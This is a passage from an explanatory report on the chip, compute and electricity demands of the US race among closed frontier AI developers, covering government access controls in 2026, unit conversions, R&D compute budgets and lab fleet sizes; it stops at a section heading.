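# Compute and energy demands of a US push toward closed frontier AI

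## What is a US push toward closed frontier AI, and how are compute and power counted?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few American companies build these models, and most keep their strongest ones closed, which means customers use them over the internet without getting a copy. These companies compete with one another and with a group of Chinese developers, many of which let anyone download their models. Building and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a single site full of these chips can use as much electricity as a large city.

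The US "push" toward closed frontier AI is a pattern driven mostly by company money. No US law or official plan makes closed AI a goal. Since mid-2026, the federal government has also influenced who may use the newest models, and it has promoted American AI of every kind abroad.

### Closed and open-weight models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, study it and train it further. The developer of a closed, or "closed-source", model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through the developer's service or that of a licensed host, such as a cloud company. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone may download and run. It is not necessarily open source, because the developer may still withhold the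 training data and code.

The terms "open" and "closed" fit models better than companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are the main American closed developers, yet OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of weights through its Llama series, now releases both open and closed models. The chip maker Nvidia also publishes weights. As of late 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

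Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep a model's weights closed. When a developer publishes weights, any cloud company can sell the same model, and competition drives the price toward the cost of running it. A developer that has spent billions on research would rather charge for access. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a user who has them can train away the model's refusals. Fear of copying strengthens both reasons, though closed weights give only partial protection. A rival can still collect a closed model's answers and train a cheaper model on them, a method known as distillation, but the closed model's developer can watch for such customers and cut them off.

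This race is driving spending on data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, would cost $32 billion in construction and computing equipment and take around two years to build. The equipment is the largest expense. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expected that AI data centres could collectively attract hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of 2027.

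### The official position on openness

In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left the choice of how to release a model to its developer. Later documents have neither reversed that position nor built much on it. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reviews the National Security Science and Technology Strategy that the White House published in August 2026. The strategy lists AI and autonomy as one of 15 critical technology areas, with 12 subfields, but its 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software development. The omission is weak evidence of a change in position, because the White House notes that the lists are not comprehensive and its science office still had to produce a separate AI plan.

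The clearest official rules on closed and open-weight models come from the Commerce Department's program for selling American AI abroad. A standing group of companies, rather than one formed for a particular sale, must offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. For a closed model, Americans must ordinarily own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds the intellectual property. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) allows an open-weight model to qualify without meeting that test if an American-controlled company deploys, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. A European open-weight model could therefore be included in an American package more easily than a European closed one. Commerce will not accept open-weight models from developers in "countries of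 concern", a legal category that includes China. The department is therefore selecting by nationality and is, if anything, slightly more lenient toward open-weight models.

### Government control of access to new models

Events in the summer of 2026 went in the opposite direction. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review 30 days before release. Before officials had set up a procedure for this, the Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The models' skill at cyberattacks had alarmed Washington and Wall Street. The White House separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that OpenAI agreed,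 as a path toward a public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

The authorities eventually lifted the export limits on Anthropic altogether, according to Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, a Russian-language account of the summer's reporting. They had first demanded a reduction in foreign nationals' use of the models, then let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations.

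In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported a stronger claim from two people familiar with the matter, who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users themselves through their cybersecurity partner programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, took the report to mean that both partner lists now needed government approval. A White House official denied the claim, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that cooperation is voluntary.

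Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that has just seen Commerce force a rival to withdraw its best models has good reason to comply with a voluntary request. But the June cases are better supported, with a named company, a named model and a chief executive's memo, while the July claim rests on anonymous sources.

The government could do this only because the models were closed. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos because the model ran on machines that Anthropic or its hosts controlled. Officials can act on an open-weight model before it is published, but they can do little afterwards. Officials who want to decide who uses a model therefore have a practical reason to prefer closed release, regardless of what the Action Plan encouraged.

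How the review works is still unclear to outsiders. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a White House framework that large developers had read but the public had not seen. Most open-source developers had missed the preview, and a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Companies that want early access need a place in a "trusted partner" programme, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that few people outside the administration understood it.

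Public test results might have clarified some of this, but the federal centre that evaluates models stopped publishing its reports. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

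In the most recent step, US officials met on 3 December 2026 with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six signatories of a voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced covers publishing model weights or choosing customers.

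### The "national champions"

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that the administration planned to designate more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters, in *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*, could not immediately verify the story. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, the programme would bundle American chips, models and other products into packages that overseas buyers could purchase easily, so that they would not turn to Chinese suppliers.

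That description matches the export scheme with the 51 percent rule. A day after the Journal's story, Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the scheme, now titled the "American SI Exports Program" ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI). Commerce chose them from 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, and several lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* lists Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the leaders, and *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) adds Salesforce. Commerce also announced a second route, opening on 30 November, for groups formed around a specific overseas deal. Those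 groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, according to Free Press Journal.

It is not quite settled whether these consortia are the Journal's champions. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, covered the champions list as a separate plan still to come. The official terminology adds to the confusion, because Commerce uses "National Champion Enterprise" in its notice to mean a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the models for a package sold in its home country.

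Selection brings priority in diplomatic introductions, export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee a licence, loan or sale. The listed benefits do not include chips or a grid connection in the United States. The programme could raise American demand for computing only indirectly, if American data centres serve requests from customers abroad.

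### From chips to FLOP

Compute is commonly counted in FLOP or in chips. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Chip counts are usually converted to equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion operations a second, on 16-bit numbers. A newer chip with 2.5 times that peak speed counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

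Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, which can do a combined 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, the company's chips would take five million seconds, or 58 days, to do the same computation. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they sustain 40 percent of peak, an illustrative figure, the job takes about 145 days.

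### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. It sits in a server with seven others, plus ordinary processors, memory, networking parts and fans. Nvidia rates the whole server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so nearly half of its power goes to parts other than the AI chips. The building also uses power for cooling and loses some in conversion. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means every 10 units of energy for computing require 2 more for everything else.

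| | One server (8 chips) | 12,500 servers (100,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | 5.6 kW | 70 MW |
| Computing load (whole servers) | 10.2 kW | 127.5 MW |
| Total site load at a PUE of 1.2 | 12.2 kW | 153 MW |
| Energy in a year at constant full load | 107 MWh | 1.34 TWh |

The table leaves out switches and storage, which would add a little. It also applies only to the H100. Nvidia's newer racks hold 72 Blackwell chips and draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. At 120 kilowatts a rack, each H100-equivalent needs about 0.67 kilowatts of computing load, roughly half of what it needs in an H100 server. Converting a forecast from H100-equivalents to megawatts therefore requires knowing which chips will be used.

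Such dense racks overheat under air cooling alone, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips and transfer the heat to water, which then releases it outdoors. Evaporative towers release the heat by evaporating some of the water. Air-cooled chillers consume far less water but generally use more electricity, which raises the PUE. Since PUE is normally a yearly average, a site's power draw on a hot afternoon can exceed what the published ratio implies.

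### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Gigawatts measure power at a moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy over time. One gigawatt running continuously for the 8,760 hours in a year uses 8.76 TWh. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, an average of roughly one gigawatt, which is the basis of Epoch AI's comparison between the city and the Abilene campus. Data centres seldom run at full load all year. At an average load of 70 percent, the 153-megawatt site would use 0.94 TWh a year instead of 1.34, so an energy forecast depends on assumed utilisation as well as the number of buildings.

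Published figures for a "one-gigawatt data centre" can refer to any of three quantities. Computing load is the power used by the servers and their networks. Total site load adds cooling and losses. Requested grid capacity is the largest draw the developer has asked a utility to be ready to supply, perhaps years ahead. With H100s and a PUE of 1.2, a gigawatt of computing load would power about 784,000 chips, while a gigawatt of site load would power about 654,000.

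A grid request can't be converted this way. The company with the 153-megawatt site might ask for 300 megawatts because it plans a second building, and it might file the same request with two utilities to see which answers first. Grid figures can also understate demand. The Abilene campus was to start on its own gas generators and connect to the grid as it grew, so its early load would barely appear in them. The sum of all requests reflects what developers hope to build, which can be far from the power their machines will draw.

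National totals can mislead in a similar way when they confuse average output with maximum output. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, up from around 5 GW when it wrote, and compared this with about 500 GW of national "power capacity". But 500 GW is close to the average output of American power plants, which generate about 4,300 TWh a year. Their combined maximum output is more than 1,200 GW. Thirty gigawatts is about 6 percent of the average and under 2.5 percent of the maximum.

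## Why does racing at the frontier raise the compute each developer needs?

National forecasts of this kind add up the plans of individual companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Each buys compute for research and development (R&D), which covers all the work done before a model is ready, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Competition raises spending on both, but most directly on R&D, because a company that wants to be first has to pay to find out what works.

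### What the compute is for

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. One form of post-training, reinforcement learning, has grown quickly since late 2024. The model attempts a maths problem or programming task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so reinforcement learning resembles inference and keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. The final training run is the pre-training and post-training that produce the released version.

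Much work comes before that run. Researchers test a new design or data mix on small models and then on larger ones, because an idea that helps a small model may fail at full scale. They use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions that another model can learn from. They also train some models that the company never releases. Regulators have tended to miss part of this work. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and officials could treat pre-training compute as a fair proxy for a model's ability. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, which the rules often don't count.

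A developer's own staff are heavy users too. AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, now write much of the code that researchers need. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* for October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. It valued that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which are presumably higher than OpenAI's own computing costs. Doubling every month would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, so that rate can only last a short time.

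Developers also need compute to serve customers. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. By 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### How little goes to the final run

The best-known estimate of how a developer divides its R&D compute budget is Epoch AI's, which puts final training runs at roughly a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI started from figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortised" over multiple years, meaning that OpenAI had spread a larger bill across those years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Adding the $3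 billion for training brings R&D to $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated that renting the chips for the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 would have cost about $500 million.

One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of that half-billion. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give about $374 million. The three low estimates together give $130 million and the three high ones nearly $1.2 billion, though all three would have to be off in the same direction to reach either total. Even at the high end, most of the $5 billion would have gone to other work.

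The $5 billion figure is uncertain. OpenAI's figures included a projection for the last quarter of the year, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates "training" from "research". The $5 billion also assumes a two-year spread, the shortest that fits the phrase "multiple years". With a four-year spread, R&D spending would have been $7 billion and the final runs' share closer to 7 percent.

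Because one company in one year could be an exception, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for other companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Both had to disclose their R&D compute spending to list in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | H2 2024 to H1 2025 |
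| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The R&D bills come from the companies' own accounts, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They divided the FLOP each model needed by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, would take 11 million chip-hours at a quarter of peak speed and cost $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu let utilisation range from 15 to 35 percent and the price from $1.50 to $3, which puts the cost of the same run between $12 million and $56 million. They compared each period's bill with the models released a quarter later, since a company pays for a model months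 before the public sees it.

Their assumption about reinforcement learning is shakier. The body of the article gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent, which would make the same work cost two to five times as much. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the R&D bill still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's bill covers fees to outside suppliers but omits hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12.3 percent. All these shares are of spending. Final runs take up a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

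Final runs account for a minority of spending in every case, and this finding is fairly reliable. It is harder to infer from it how much compute working at the frontier adds. A follower can learn from the leaders' publications, from rumours, or by distilling their models, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The absolute amounts differ far more than the shares, with OpenAI spending 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Part of that gap comes from the extra spending needed to go first, and part from OpenAI having more money.

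### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published more recent figures in October 2026, in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, no more than 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers and no more than another 7 percent to free use of Claude, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. In the first half of 2025, paying customers accounted for up to 44 percent. Anthropic's spending rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, and about 70 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use.

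Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them, so outsiders can't separate research from other uses, such as accountants using Claude. The customers' share may also be low because Anthropic was short of chips. It told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, so with more chips it might have served more people.

Developers have a reason to resist giving customers a larger share of their compute. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a company that spends most of its compute on inference is in effect saying that better models are no longer worth the investment, which would make it little more than a cloud provider. The leading developers still think they are, and expect today's models to look poor within a year. They sell current models partly to persuade investors to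 fund the next ones.

### How competition turns into demand for chips

Leads at the frontier are small and brief. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's previous model 162, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed frontier in the spring. Customers notice small differences and switch developers. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's. Meanwhile, daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold from early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize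 profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

With so little time between releases, a developer can't test ideas one after another. Suppose a team has twelve ideas that each need 5,000 chips for two weeks. Testing them in sequence takes 24 weeks on 5,000 chips, while testing them all at once takes two weeks on 60,000 chips. The amount of computing is the same, but the company needs twelve times as many chips, and once it has them it will use them for more experiments. A developer without rivals would also want better models, but it could work through the list slowly and wait for cheaper hardware.

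OpenAI's work on GPT-5 is a documented example of time pressure and shows why the size of a final run can mislead. New post-training methods had made it possible to match an existing model with about a tenth of the pre-training. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the result of $200 million and $2 million under the old methods. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, data and time while Anthropic's models were consistently beating its own at coding. OpenAI chose the smaller model and released it in August 2025.

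GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion. Epoch AI inferred this account without an explanation from OpenAI. It expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training compute by perhaps ten times every four months. Once post-training is as large as pre-training, scaling it further means scaling the whole compute budget.

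Developers must also buy chips well before they know what they will need. Anthropic links its present revenue to capacity it ordered 12 to 18 months earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute to start at the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* reports his view that misjudging the growth rate by a single year would be enough to cause this.

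Ordering too little compute is also risky, because customers whom a developer can't serve may go to a rival. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that even record spending on data centres, then heading for nearly $700 billion that year, was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A developer that runs short has to rent at a premium. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, roughly double the hourly price on the open market. Both risks give a company in a close race reason to order early and generously.

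Revenue from each release helps pay for the next round. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Until recently, sales alone couldn't have financed the race. Anthropic's revenue was half its compute bill in the first half of 2025 and nearly twice the bill in the first half of 2026. Investors covered the difference, and they still supply a lot of money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it.

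The race also explains why developers give their own agents a share of scarce chips. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its models do more and more of the research on their successors, and Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The warning may overstate the company's worry, since a prospectus usually lists every way the business could fail. But Anthropic would accept a slower pace only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, which indicates that it is racing.

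### How large the fleets have become

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates chip counts from those disclosures by assuming that each year's additions matched the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | Compute spending in the year |
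|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | n/a |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | $16.3 billion |

Power roughly tripled each year, and computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI didn't say whether its gigawatt figures measure computing load or total site load, but Epoch AI puts a 90 percent chance on computing load. If they measure total site load, OpenAI would have had not much more than a million chips at the end of 2025. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending and rental prices gives 1.64 million, which supports the computing-load reading.

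OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

Anthropic's computing capacity is less certain. The usual figure for the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, comes from an investor memo by OpenAI, which had an interest in how its rival looked. Epoch AI converts it to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, although its power capacity in the memo is about 75 percent of OpenAI's. Both can be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late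 in the year or paid less for it. Many of its chips are Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, which cost less to rent than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, equal to 470,000 H100s, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

Anthropic's spending has since accelerated. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion by Tom's Hardware's count, with some running as late as 2036. If Anthropic took delivery of everything in the five largest deals, it would pay about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its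 annual revenue at the pace of mid-2026. It must pay Google and Amazon at least $110 billion each whether or not it uses the chips, so the spending would continue for years even if the race slowed.

xAI has gone a different way. Its data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, held most of its roughly 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a third of OpenAI's total. In 2026 it agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The contract could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A developer that falls behind in the race can evidently earn more from its chips by renting them to a competitor, so a slower xAI doesn't necessarily mean less demand for power in Memphis.

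### Why the frontier labs still used under half of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025. Chip makers had by then sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, but operators need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. On that basis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the operating total, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent.

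Epoch AI has since estimated each lab's compute, with September medians of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for xAI. They add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the total if installation takes one quarter and 51 percent if it takes two. "Under half" therefore depends on installation being reasonably quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reported about three months in May 2025 and only weeks later that year, which favours the lower share. The medians for Google and Meta are the least certain. DeepMind's, for example, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

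Much of the remainder sits inside the same companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that goes to its cloud business, much of it for outside customers. Search, advertising and other services share the rest with DeepMind. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, and used many of them to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Outside the five, smaller developers train language models, companies run open-weight ones, and others use AI chips for video, biology and robotics. So the race among frontier labs explains only part of the data-centre boom, and it doesn't account for most of the chips in place at the end of 2025. It explains more of the growth in compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than everyone else.

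### How long the leaders can outgrow everyone else

A company's stock of chips can grow faster than the world's only while the company can take over chips that others hold or claim a rising share of new ones. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five.

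The result is sensitive to how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's growth will approach the same rate, which the last column below uses.

| Years from start | Share if the world grows 3x | Share if the world grows 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
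| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | no chips left to absorb |
| 5 | 84% | no chips left to absorb |

If more labs raced, they would use up the world's supply of AI chips sooner. If all five labs together started with 38 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold every AI chip in under three and a half years, by the first half of 2029. That case is less realistic, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their labs' compute is growing, and xAI is renting part of its own to others.

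The leaders may also slow down on their own. If OpenAI's forecast for 2027 means 12 GW by the end of that year, its power capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, down from three. With better chips, its computing capacity would grow perhaps 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a lab's share of the world's computing capacity would take more than six years to double if the world total triples each year, or about two and a half years if the total grows 2.5 times a year, as in Epoch AI's original example. The time left depends on the ratio between the lab's growth rate and the world's, and forecasters are unsure of both.

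Once the leaders hold most of the world's chips, their compute can't grow faster than chip production. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that hyperscalers, the largest cloud data centre operators, were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling the labs' compute from there, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. It thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, frontier developers would keep adding chips, because even flat spending buys new and better ones each year, but they could no longer quadruple their compute annually.

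## Does keeping models closed add to the demand?

OpenAI and Anthropic would need huge numbers of chips even if they published their weights, because a developer has to find out what works before it has anything to publish. Keeping weights private has smaller effects, some of which raise the total and some of which lower it. Secrecy leads rivals to repeat one another's research, and customers' payments for closed models buy more chips. But high prices hold down use, and a closed developer can serve all its customers from a few large sites that stay busy. Compared with an open frontier, a closed one probably uses more computing for research and less for inference, though nobody has measured this.

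Comparing open and closed developers doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while xAI's closed Grok 4 took more than 80 times as much. Moonshot is a follower with far less money, which probably explains more of that gap than its decision to publish its weights. OpenAI releases both open and closed models, but gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, was much smaller than GPT-5, which it released two days later and kept closed. No developer publishes the weights of the leading model, so nobody can observe how much compute an open leader would use.

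### Repeated experiments

Closed developers publish little about their methods and almost nothing about failed experiments, so each has to find out for itself what doesn't work. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If the same is true of its rivals, much of the rest could be going to work that another developer has already done.

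Suppose five developers each spend 10 units of compute, 1 on the final run and 9 on experiments, and half of each developer's experiments (4.5 units) duplicate the work of the other four. If they ran the duplicated experiments once and shared the results, their total use would fall from 50 units to 32.

| | Each works alone | Duplicated half done once |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 5 | 5 |
| Experiments that only one developer needs | 22.5 | 22.5 |
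| Experiments that all five need | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 50 | 32 |

The saving is proportional to the overlap, so if a tenth of the experiments are in common instead of half, it shrinks from 18 units to 3.6. Nobody has published a measurement of the real overlap, and outsiders can't measure it while the experiments are secret.

Some repetition is also useful. Two teams that try the same idea use different data, model sizes and training recipes, and one may succeed where the other gave up. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), three techniques in DeepSeek's V3 paper let the company train the best openly available pre-trained model of its day with a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3, the next best. A single shared research programme might have settled on Meta's approach and stopped looking for a better one. But DeepSeek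 also drew on other people's published work, and several of the methods behind V3's efficiency came from American researchers (Grogan, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026).

That example concerns published methods rather than published weights. People who download a model get the final result but learn very little about what its developer tried along the way. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Rivals could therefore publish all their weights and still duplicate much of one another's research. A closed developer could also publish its failed experiments without giving away its model.

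Open weights save compute for companies that build on them. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, avoided a pre-training run by using Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. The saving is small by frontier standards, since all of K2.5's training would take less than two days on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, compared with 145 days for Grok 4's.

Developers would probably use any larger saving for other work. In the example, each developer ends up with 3.6 units to spare, which a company in a close race would use on ideas it had put off. Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted chips whether it uses them or not, so it would have little reason to leave them idle. Sharing research would then speed up progress without reducing any developer's demand for power.

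### Busy sites and idle machines

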